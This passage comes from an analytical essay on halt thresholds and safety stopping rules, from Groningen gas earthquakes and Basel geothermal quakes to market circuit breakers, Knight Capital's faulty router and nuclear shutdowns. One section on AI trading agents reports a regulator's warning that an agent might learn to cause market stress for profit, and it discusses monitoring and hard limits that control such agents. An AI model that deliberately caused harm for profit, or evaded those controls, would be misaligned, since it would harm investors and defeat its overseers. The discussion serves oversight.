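On 14 November 2025, two years after regular production ended, an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 struck Zeerijp again, and more than 3,000 new damage reports followed. The earthquake was one of 31 near the field that year. Six of them reached magnitude 1.5, the same number as in 2024, according to *KNMI* (2026), a report of the institute's count by the local broadcaster OOG TV.

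The earthquakes happen because pressure in the field has not yet evened out. NAM produced for longer in the south, so the pressure is lower there and gas still moves southwards underground. OOG TV's *Kans op forse aardbeving van 3.0 of hoger in Groningen blijft bestaan* (2026) reports that NAM estimates the chance of at least one quake of magnitude 3.0 or more at 14% for 2025, 13% for 2026 and 12% for 2027, or about one in three over the three years. For magnitude 3.6 or more, the estimate for 2026 is 2.5%.

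*Earthquake of 2.8 shakes northern Groningen* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a quake near Zandeweer on 21 August 2026 that people felt in four nearby villages. KNMI attributed it to gas extraction. Smaller fields in the province are still producing gas and may continue until the end of 2032, but KNMI also expects quakes from the main field for decades.

### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on every gain and loss and compares the totals. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that make some people better off and others worse off. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. If they do pay in full, nobody loses, and the case against the change is much weaker.

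Groningen easily passes this test financially. By the inquiry's figures, the field earned the state about €363 billion after inflation, and Shell and ExxonMobil shared another €66 billion, according to DutchNews.nl's *Damning report slams state, oil companies for Groningen gas failures* (2023). The government has allocated €22.5 billion to the region in current and future funding (DutchNews.nl, 2023), about 6% of the state's income from the field. Before the field closed, only about 1% of the revenue had gone to the province, according to NL Times.

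But a total for sixty years is the wrong figure for judging any single decision. The choice in 2013 was between producing 54 bcm and producing less. *Gaswinning Groningen-veld* (Van Veldhoven, 2013), another motion in parliament, put the possible loss of revenue from a cut at several billion euros. Much of that revenue would only have been delayed, because NAM could sell the gas later. At 3% interest, receiving €5 billion five years late would have cost the state about €700 million.

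The oil companies objected that a cut could end production altogether. Shell called it an "anchorless quagmire" in a memo, since if less production was safer, none would be safest, and the postponed gas might never be extracted. The companies were right that cuts would lead to a complete halt. A fair calculation for 2013 would have included some chance of never recovering the postponed gas, as well as the damage and danger that a cut would avoid.

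Compensation worked badly. NAM was liable for damage and also had a large say in what counted as damage, until the government took over the claims in 2018. One resident counted sixty different people who came to her house about the damage in 2015 alone. Even if the national accounts show a surplus, those who gained from the gas have not compensated those it harmed if they could pay in full but dispute every crack.

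### Gross disproportion

British safety law requires employers to take a safety measure even when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit. They must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal interpreted in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported mine roadway had given way and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse the measure only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

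The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has never set a threshold for when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Its guidance cites suggestions made at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which ranged from about twice the benefit when the risk to the public is low to about ten times when it is high.

Suppose each of the four people living in a house has an annual risk of death of 5 in 100,000, and strengthening the house would lower this to 1 in 100,000. Over thirty years the work would prevent 0.0048 deaths on average. At an assumed €3 million per death prevented, the benefit is €14,400.

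| Rule | Most the owner must spend |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | €14,400 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | €43,200 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | €144,000 |

If the work costs €100,000, it fails ordinary analysis, and the British test requires it only if the factor is about seven or more. Whether the work is required under that test therefore depends on the factor, which the law does not set.

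The test suits Groningen in one way, because NAM and the ministry would have had to prove that a cut was unreasonable, instead of residents having to prove that it was necessary. It is less suited to the harm there, which was mostly damage and distress, because it measures risk to life and gives little weight to either. At a factor of ten, the €500 million nitrogen plant would have been compulsory on safety grounds alone only if it prevented about 17 deaths.

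### Harms that sums cannot justify

Both methods let a large enough number of small benefits outweigh a serious harm to one person. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued against this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching.

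In Scanlon's theory, an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and no one suffers all the viewers' disappointments combined. Each viewer can therefore complain only of missing fifteen minutes of football, which is trivial next to what Jones suffers.

In Groningen, the comparison is between one resident and one other Dutch citizen. If the country had an average of 15 million inhabitants over the sixty years, the state's revenue came to about €400 per person per year. Few people would accept an unsafe house for that amount. Somebody without heating in a hard winter has a far stronger claim, and that claim was the ministry's best argument. GasTerra's estimate of 27 bcm undermines it, because it implies that the other half of the 2013 output was not needed for heating.

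Critics reply that Scanlon's view would forbid too much. Building the transmitter mast would probably injure some workers as badly as Jones, and hardly anyone thinks this makes television wrong. Scanlon raised the example himself and answered that the builders may proceed if they take reasonable precautions. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), instead defends comparing people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. A small risk in return for a real benefit may be acceptable to every worker. That defence was available in Groningen in 1963, when nobody knew about the earthquakes, but not in 2013, when everyone knew which villages would suffer.

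Scanlon's position also has trouble with harms of nearly equal severity, such as one person dying and a thousand people each losing a leg. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?*, Alex Voorhoeve (2014) proposes counting the number of people affected when the smaller harm is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. On his view, many families losing their heating could outweigh a collapsed house, but many taxpayers each paying a few more euros could not.

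German law sets a firmer limit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if nothing else could save people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in February 2006. The judges held that killing innocent passengers to save others would treat them as mere objects and violate their right to life and human dignity. They rejected the argument that the passengers were about to die anyway, and called it unrealistic to claim that people consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. They also doubted that a minister could know enough in the few minutes available.

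The ruling does not forbid every trade-off. The court did not raise this objection to shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, and it left open what the state might do against an attack meant to destroy the whole political community.

In 2017, a German ethics commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the same court, applied similar reasoning to automated driving. Its ninth rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another in an unavoidable accident, so a car may not steer into one bystander to spare two. Under the same rule, programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable, and those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

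These two parts of the rule are compatible if the benefit is spread widely enough. Software that brakes earlier lowers everyone's risk before any accident, including the risk to people it later fails to save. If the software instead singles out a bystander, it puts that person in more danger to protect someone else. Gas extraction is more like the second case, because national income grew while the risk to particular villages rose.

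### What changes the answer

Neither the court nor the commission was judging damaged houses. A state must be able to impose some local burdens, or it could not build a railway. How easily such a burden can be defended depends on several features of the case.

Real consent would matter most, but the residents of Groningen never agreed to the earthquakes, and the terms of the partnership between the state and the oil companies stayed secret until 2018. Living above the field does not amount to consent any more than boarding an aircraft does, particularly for people who cannot sell their damaged houses.

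Taking turns bearing a burden can partly replace consent to it. Rolling blackouts are tolerable largely because each district takes its turn and later benefits when others take theirs. In Groningen, geology determined where the earthquakes happened, so people in Amsterdam could not take a turn. Without rotation, the arrangement depended more on compensation, so slow compensation was a failure of the whole arrangement and not just of its administration.

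The more severe a harm is, the less compensation can make up for it. Money can pay for a new chimney, but it cannot make up for a death, and it is only a rough substitute for harms in between, such as years of fear. This supports setting a limit on the risk anyone may be exposed to, whatever others gain, and allowing trade-offs with full compensation below that limit. The Dutch norm could be such a limit for the risk of death, but nothing comparable existed for repeated damage.

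Many philosophers also think it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The earthquakes were a side effect, since NAM would have earned just as much if no house had been damaged. Load shedding saves the grid by disconnecting customers, so those customers are closer to being a means. Yet load shedding in an emergency is much easier to defend than the gas output of 2013. The distinction between means and side effect matters greatly when a state decides to kill. For lesser harms it seems to matter less than whether the benefit is needed, how severe the harm is and whether the same people always bear it.

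By early 2013, the case against the Groningen output was overwhelming on these criteria. The residents had not consented, others could not take turns bearing the burden, and compensation was poor. The only benefit strong enough to weigh against this, heating other people's homes, did not depend on the extra gas.

### A larger earthquake after the stop at Basel

The harm in Groningen also outlasted the decision to stop. In its advice for 2022–2023, Staatstoezicht op de Mijnen (2022) found that pressure evening out in the gas field now drove the earthquakes more than production did, so NAM could no longer limit them by changing how it produced gas. Halting production after this point removes one cause of the earthquakes, but the effects continue for years.

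A project in Basel, Switzerland, showed the same problem within a single day. In December 2006 engineers pumped high-pressure water down a five-kilometre well into hot granite to open cracks for a geothermal power station. Water under pressure pushes the two sides of a fault apart, so they slip more easily. After six days a quake of magnitude 2.6 exceeded the project's safety threshold, and the operator stopped pumping. *Earthquakes Induced by the Stimulation of an Enhanced Geothermal System below Basel* (Deichmann and Giardini, 2009) reports that quakes of magnitude 2.7 and 3.4 followed later that day. The larger released about 16 times as much energy as the quake that had triggered the stop. Three more quakes above magnitude 3 occurred in the next two months, and the authorities eventually abandoned the project.

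Stopping the pumps did not make the site safe, because high-pressure water remained in the rock, where it kept spreading and could reach new parts of the fault. The operator opened the well to let the water flow back only after the strongest quake.

### How low to set the red light

Basel had a *traffic-light system*, a set of rules linking earthquake readings to what the operator must do. Bommer and colleagues described an early version for a geothermal field in El Salvador in 2006. Green means pumping continues, amber means caution, such as a lower flow, and red means stop. Most schemes use magnitude because seismometers provide it within minutes, though some also use ground motion.

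The red light has to be set well below the magnitude people will tolerate. Verdon and Bommer (2021), in *Green, Yellow, Red, or Out of the Blue?*, examined earthquake sequences from hydraulic fracturing in several countries. In a quarter of them, the quakes grew stronger after pumping stopped, by up to 1.6 magnitude units. If people will tolerate quakes up to magnitude 3.0, the red light would be set at 1.4 (3.0 minus 1.6).

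That is still not low enough, because the quake that triggers the stop may itself be much larger than the previous ones. Verdon and Bommer found that most such jumps were smaller than two magnitude units, and concluded that the red light may have to be as much as two units below the magnitude to avoid. In this example, that means stopping at magnitude 1.0.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Earthquakes usually become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Suppose an average of one more quake at or above the red-light level follows the stop. The chances of reaching magnitude 3.0 are then as follows.

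| Red light at magnitude | Triggering quake is already 3.0 or more | A later quake is 3.0 or more | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| 2.2 | 16% | 15% | 28% |
| 1.4 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A margin of 0.8, the growth seen at Basel, leaves more than a one in four chance of exceeding the tolerable level. The margin needs to be even larger if many quakes follow the stop. With ten later quakes instead of one, even a red light at 1.0 would leave about a 10% chance that one of them reached 3.0.

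Groningen is the extreme case, because the quakes continue for years after production stops. By the same rule, six quakes a year of magnitude 1.5 or more imply about a 17% annual chance of one reaching 3.0. NAM's more detailed estimate for 2026, with no production from the field, is similar at 13%.

A very low threshold does not guarantee safety either. Britain set its red light for fracking at magnitude 0.5, but a quake that reached it only required the operator to pause and review before continuing. A magnitude 2.9 quake struck at Preston New Road in Lancashire in August 2019, more than two days after the last pumping. The government suspended fracking in England that November.

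Stopping early causes many unnecessary stops. If quakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, there are about a hundred of magnitude 1.0 or more for every one of 3.0 or more, so most of the wells halted at 1.0 would never have done any damage. This is acceptable for a single geothermal well under a city. But a gas field that heats most of a country can't be switched off at the first tremor unless a substitute is ready, which is why the nitrogen plant mattered as much as any threshold.

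## Automatic halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges also stop trading at thresholds chosen in advance. Unlike the rock under Basel, a market can react to the threshold before reaching it, because traders know where it is. Some halts cover one share and others the whole market, and they last from a few seconds to the rest of the day.

### How selling spreads

Suppose ten investment funds each hold €500 million of shares, bought with €100 million of their own money and €400 million of loans. Each fund's risk limit caps its holdings at five times its own money. If share prices fall 2%, each fund loses €10 million, leaving it with €490 million of shares and €90 million of its own money, a ratio of 5.4. To get back to five, its software sells €40 million of shares.

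To stay within their limits, the ten funds sell €400 million in total. If sales of that size lower prices by another 1%, each fall causes a further fall half as large, so the spread number is 0.5 and the first 2% becomes about 4% in total. But if half the buyers have withdrawn, the same sales might lower prices by 2%. The spread number is then 1, and the funds, each still obeying its own limit, keep selling until they run low on shares.

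A halt can help by giving buyers time to return, so that each sale lowers the price less. It does not change the loans or the limits.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the two responsible regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It starts with an investor who wanted protection against falling share prices and, at 2:32 p.m., began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a future, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

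The investor left the selling to an algorithm. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. A sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

Volume was a poor guide to how many contracts the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm counted all these trades as volume. If each contract it sold changed hands five times in the next minute, it would sell another 0.45 contracts in response. If each changed hands more than about eleven times, it would sell more than one additional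 contract for every contract it had sold.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices climbed.

The timing is good evidence that the pause helped. Traders could learn little about American companies in five seconds, so returning buyers explain the recovery better than news does. But this happened only once, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. Prices had already fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, who might have stopped the fall a few seconds later anyway.

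The pause also did not protect individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, and these halts removed buyers just as sell orders arrived. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from their earlier level, some at a cent or less. Each firm had put itself in a safe state, like the Spanish power plants that disconnected early, but this harmed the market. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, and most prices had recovered by 3 p.m.

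The cause of the crash is still in dispute. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the big order made up less than 9% of trading while it was being carried out. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders.

After the crash, regulators introduced short trading pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, exchanges imposed 1,278 of these pauses, mostly on exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper, but they could not do this reliably while trading in the fund or some of its shares kept stopping. Whether a pause brings buyers back therefore depends partly on whether trading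 in related securities has also stopped.

### Knight Capital's 212 orders

Two years after the 2010 crash, Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of American share trading, sent millions of orders by mistake and had no procedure for stopping. The regulator's findings, in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), trace the error to an update of the firm's order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

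A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally stopped sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on and did not retest the function. The new code reused the switch that had turned on the old function.

When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began to fill customers' orders repeatedly. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost over $460 million.

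From about 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the disabled function, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, managers could see positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic block at the limit would have taken effect almost at once.

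Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to repeat orders too. Shutting the router down would have been safer, but Knight had no procedures for doing so when it malfunctioned.

Knight's trades harmed other investors but did not set off a general crash. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, the first under the agency's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

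### One order through the checks

The market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to stop a bad order before it enters the market. A broker who discovers the error afterwards already owns the shares. Suppose a customer orders 500 shares at up to $20.10 each when the market price is $20.00. The checks might run as follows, with settings invented for this example.

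| Check | Condition for sending the order | Result | An error it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5% of the market price | Pass, at 0.5% above | $201 typed instead of $20.10 |
| Size | No more than 10,000 shares | Pass, at 500 | 500,000 typed instead of 500 |
| Credit | Customer's purchases and open orders total at most $50,000 | Pass, at $30,000 plus $10,050 | A second such order, which would bring the total to $50,100 |
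| Duplicates | Shares sent out do not exceed shares ordered | Pass, with none sent yet | Sending 500 shares again after the first 500 |
| Shut-off | Router is connected and within its order rate | Pass | A router sending thousands of orders for one customer |

The order goes out only if it passes every check, so the checks block orders by default. The first four correspond to the rule's specific requirements on erroneous orders and on credit and capital limits. The shut-off follows from the rule's general duty to manage risk. The SEC faulted Knight under that duty for giving staff no guidance on when to disconnect a failing system.

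Where checks are placed matters as much as how many there are. Knight had controls on orders entering its router, and the 212 customer orders were valid. The router generated the excess orders after those controls. Many of the small orders it sent out could have passed individual price or size checks, but comparing the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered would have caught the repetition.

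Similar checks would probably not have stopped the large E-Mini order of 2010. The order was genuine, and the algorithm split it into small pieces. The danger came from the speed of selling and from how other traders responded, and a broker can't judge either from one order. This is a reason to have market-wide halts as well.

### Market-wide halts and the rush to sell

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

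China introduced a tighter version in January 2016. A 5% fall in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the system's first day, and again on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the system that night.

Critics blamed the *magnet effect*, the idea that traders rush to sell as a halt approaches and so bring it about. Suppose the market is just above the threshold for closing, and a fund must decide whether to sell now or wait. Selling in a hurry would lower the price it gets by 1%. If the market closes first, the fund expects to lose 3% overnight. It should sell at once if it thinks the chance of a closure is above one in three, and every fund that does so raises that chance for the others. If the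 halt lasted only 15 minutes and cost the fund 0.5%, waiting would be better even if the halt were certain.

China's design encouraged the rush to sell because the second threshold was only two percentage points below the first, and reaching it stopped trading until the next day. But worries about the currency and the economy were also driving prices down, so a large fall was likely even without the halts. The index rose about 2% on 8 January, the first day after the halt rule was suspended, though the regulator had also just restricted sales by large shareholders.

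Theory mostly supports the idea that the prospect of a halt can make one more likely. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that traders may bring sales forward when they fear a halt. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) presented a model in which volatility rises near the threshold for a halt and the market becomes more likely to reach it.

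The evidence from real markets is less consistent. In Taiwan, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit. They found only weak evidence that prices fell faster near the lower limit, the one a panic would reach. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that pauses in trading single shares on the American exchange Nasdaq helped traders arrive at a new price but left volatility higher afterwards.

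In all these studies, researchers need to know how fast the market would have fallen without a threshold, which is difficult to determine because a market about to reach one is usually already falling fast.

The American halts of March 2020 are weaker evidence about the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as an index nears a halt threshold, than their number suggests. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days, but on three of them it did so within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so there was hardly any time for a rush to build up. The only real test is 18 March, when the halt came just before 1 p.m. On 16 March the index came within one percentage point of the second threshold but did not reach it, which is some evidence against a strong magnet effect.

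A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the four halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members run the system they were judging, but trading did resume in an orderly way each time, and nothing like the Chinese sequence followed. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A halt can bring back missing buyers but cannot reduce the economic damage of a pandemic, so these further falls were not a failure if investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less.

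On this evidence, short halts with widely spaced thresholds are worth keeping. A threshold that shuts the market for the day is riskier, particularly if it is close to another threshold.

### When AI agents place the orders

Regulators have begun to consider trading by AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own actions. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such systems might take similar positions and sell at the same time. It also said that a system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, added AI agents to its oversight report for 2026. It suggested that firms monitor agents' access, decide where a human must approve an action, and restrict what agents can do.

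*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between review, which catches bad actions, reversibility, which undoes them, and prevention, which puts an action beyond the agent's reach. It argues that only prevention works against the worst outcomes. According to their theorem, no amount of review or reversibility lowers the worst-case loss from irreversible harm below a certain floor. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper, dated August 2026, is preliminary and gives only their own views.

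The proof measures the average loss in the worst 1% of an agent's sessions. In their example, up to 0.59% of sessions end in a catastrophe costing at least $50,000. These sessions make up at least 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $30,000. In general, if p is the chance of a catastrophe, θ its minimum cost and 1 − τ the share of worst sessions, the average is at least

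θ × min(1, p/(1 − τ)).

The firm in the example will accept only $2,500. Review and reversibility can shrink recoverable losses to almost nothing, but the $30,000 remains.

Four assumptions support this result:

- Losses add up from separate parts.
- Review and reversibility reduce recoverable losses by a steadily compounding percentage.
- Neither of them affects irreversible losses at all, while prevention reduces these in direct proportion.
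- The firm judges risk by the average of its worst cases, across a finite list of attack scenarios.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result depends on it and is not a universal law. If review stops a share q of catastrophic actions, the floor shrinks to 1 − q of its former size. In their simulation, where catastrophes cost more than the minimum, the average loss in the worst 1% is about $148,000. Review would have to stop just over 98% of catastrophes to bring that below $2,500. That is a demanding standard, but testing can establish whether a check is reliable enough to meet it.

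In a real market, review and prevention are also hard to tell apart. The paper counts a hard limit applied as orders leave the firm as prevention, and a person's approval of a suspicious order as review, but both can stop an order before it trades. Prevention can also fail. Knight's price control capped how far an order's price could stray from the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 orders.

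#### Whether monitoring can help in time

The paper also argues that no monitor, however fast, changes the chance of a catastrophe while the agent runs. It assumes that a catastrophe is complete in an instant and that nothing a controller does during operation changes the rate at which catastrophes occur. As in the ruin argument, the chance of at least one catastrophe grows over time. If catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of one per century, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9.5%.

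The assumption may be close to the truth for a single ruinous trade, but Knight's loss came from millions of small trades, each practically irreversible. Stopping after one minute would have prevented most of them. Acting on the 8:01 emails by disconnecting the router before the opening would have prevented all 4 million executions. Halting on a warning sign does lower the rate of later harm, contrary to the assumption.

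The paper treats such gradual harm separately and finds that monitoring is useful if it is fast enough. In its trading example, an agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second takes about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem with confidence, which leaves time to act. Detection requires many checks, so the delay grows with the interval between them. With one check every 30 seconds, detection would take over 17 minutes. By the same formula, the monitor must check at least every 0.57 seconds to detect the drift before the agent reaches its limit.

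Trades can also sometimes be reversed. American share trades settle one business day after the deal, and exchanges can cancel obvious errors, as they did in 2010. After Knight's error, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the other party to a trade may already have acted on it. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a delay before an action becomes final gives a controller time to intervene, but they classify the delay as prevention, which makes their claim harder to refute but less informative.

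The paper is most useful on agents that share a model. It uses invented figures to compare how much protection each agent needs against recoverable losses. A single agent needs $2,245. Each of 256 independent agents needs $153, because their losses rarely coincide. If all 256 run on the same underlying AI model, each needs $782, and adding more agents barely reduces that amount. For trading, the paper recommends using different models and setting a hard limit on the agents' combined orders.

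A combined limit is harder to enforce than anything in the market access rule, because brokers and exchanges can each count the orders they handle but ordinarily cannot tell which ones come from the same AI model. Until somebody can, a hundred firms could each pass every check while their agents all sell at once, and the market-wide halt would be the first control to respond to the total.

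## Two halts that caused harm

Stopping a stock market costs people money, but stopping power stations or a fleet of cars can also be deadly, because people depend on heating and clear roads. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan stopped all its nuclear reactors, most of which had not failed, and economists have since linked the higher electricity prices that followed to deaths in cold weather. On a smaller scale, driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped to request advice during a power cut in December 2025, and one blocked an ambulance.

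### Japan's reactors from 2011 to 2026

When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as intended. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power, so it still needs cooling. The tsunami knocked out the electricity for the cooling systems, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

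Japan had 54 reactors at the time, 37 of them in operation. Operators stopped those still running over the following months, mostly for routine inspections, and did not get permission to restart them. By May 2012, none was operating.

The first restart under stricter safety rules came in August 2015, on the southern island of Kyushu. The fifteenth came on 21 January 2026, when Tokyo's power company, TEPCO, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa that had been idle for 13 years and 10 months, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). Only 33 of the original reactors are still operable. Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity* reports that they produced about a third of their potential output in the 2025 financial year. No more restarts are due in the 2026 financial year, because no other plant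 has both passed its safety review and won local consent.

### From lost output to deaths in the cold

In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) traced how the stopped reactors led to deaths. They used monthly records for 2007 to 2014 from Japan's 21 largest cities, where 28% of the country's population lived.

Power companies replaced the lost output mostly with imported coal, oil and gas, which cost more. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on reactors, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had none. Companies needed the government's approval for each increase, so prices jumped at different times in different regions. This let the researchers compare cities where the price had just jumped with cities where it had not.

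A 10% price rise cut household electricity use by an estimated 3%, though statistical uncertainty makes anything from about 1% to 5% plausible. The response took two months, probably because people learn the price from last month's bill. The fall was clear in winter but not in summer, and most Japanese heaters run on electricity.

Each extra hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028%, or about 0.7% for a full day, compared with hours at 15 to 19 °C. A 10% higher electricity price added roughly another 0.01% per freezing hour. Prices made no measurable difference in milder weather, and the extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, which cold makes worse. Both patterns fit with people living in colder homes.

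Neidell and colleagues estimate the toll at 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 over four years. Scaling this up to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths.

The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. If prices rose by 14% in a region without reactors, part of the increase elsewhere probably had other causes, such as expensive oil, but the total was calculated as if the halt caused all of it. Exposure to cold was also very uneven. Sapporo had 2,011 hours below freezing a year, while the cities around Tokyo had 43. Only about one in twenty of the people studied lived in Sapporo, but they experienced roughly three-fifths of the whole group's freezing hours. Homes in the north also use more kerosene and gas for heating. The effect remained when the researchers left out the northern cities, but a national total based on such uneven exposure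 could be much too high or much too low.

### Deaths from the accident and accidents avoided

According to the same paper, no deaths were yet directly attributable to radiation. One projection puts the eventual number of radiation deaths at 130. The evacuation had caused an estimated 1,232 deaths by March 2015.

Together these come to 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths estimated for the cities. The claim that the halt killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the national extrapolation. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an early version of the paper, made that claim in its abstract. The 2022 revision keeps it only in the main text.

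The paper presents its findings as evidence for Sunstein's objection that precautions carry risks of their own. They are good evidence for that, but comparing the two death tolls doesn't show whether the halt was a mistake. Stopping other reactors could only prevent another accident, not undo the one at Fukushima, so the halt's benefit depends on how likely another accident was and how many people it would have killed.

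If the halt caused 4,500 deaths in four years, it would have had to prevent at least as many expected deaths to avoid a net loss of life. That would mean preventing more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima, counting deaths from the evacuation. It could also mean preventing a 4.5% chance, over those four years, of an accident that killed 100,000 people, which is far more than most estimates for Chernobyl. The halt also left some risk, because the fuel stayed at the plants and still needed some cooling.

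Stopping every reactor for four years is hard to defend if deaths are the only harm counted. But an accident also forces people from their homes and makes land unusable, and in 2011 nobody could be sure which other plants had similar weaknesses. That uncertainty justified stopping each plant long enough to check its flood defences and backup power. It is a weaker reason to keep a plant shut for years after that check.

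The checks mattered because a reactor can appear to be within its limits when somebody has understated the shaking it must withstand. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). In July the regulator said the company had tried to cover up evidence, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors. The falsification doesn't prove that an earthquake would have damaged the plant.

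### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed almost half of its nuclear plants immediately after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022, although none of them had failed. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They applied machine learning to hourly power plant records to work out how other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

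They estimate that the phase-out costs society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They argue that policymakers could conclude it was worthwhile only if they significantly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), the first version of the paper, put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and the estimate has since come down. More than 70% of the $12 billion came from some 1,100 extra deaths a year, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). This implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on how the researchers price a life. The number of deaths is also an estimate, based on what the extra pollution would do, and nobody can identify the people who died.

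### Who bore the risk, and whether money would have helped

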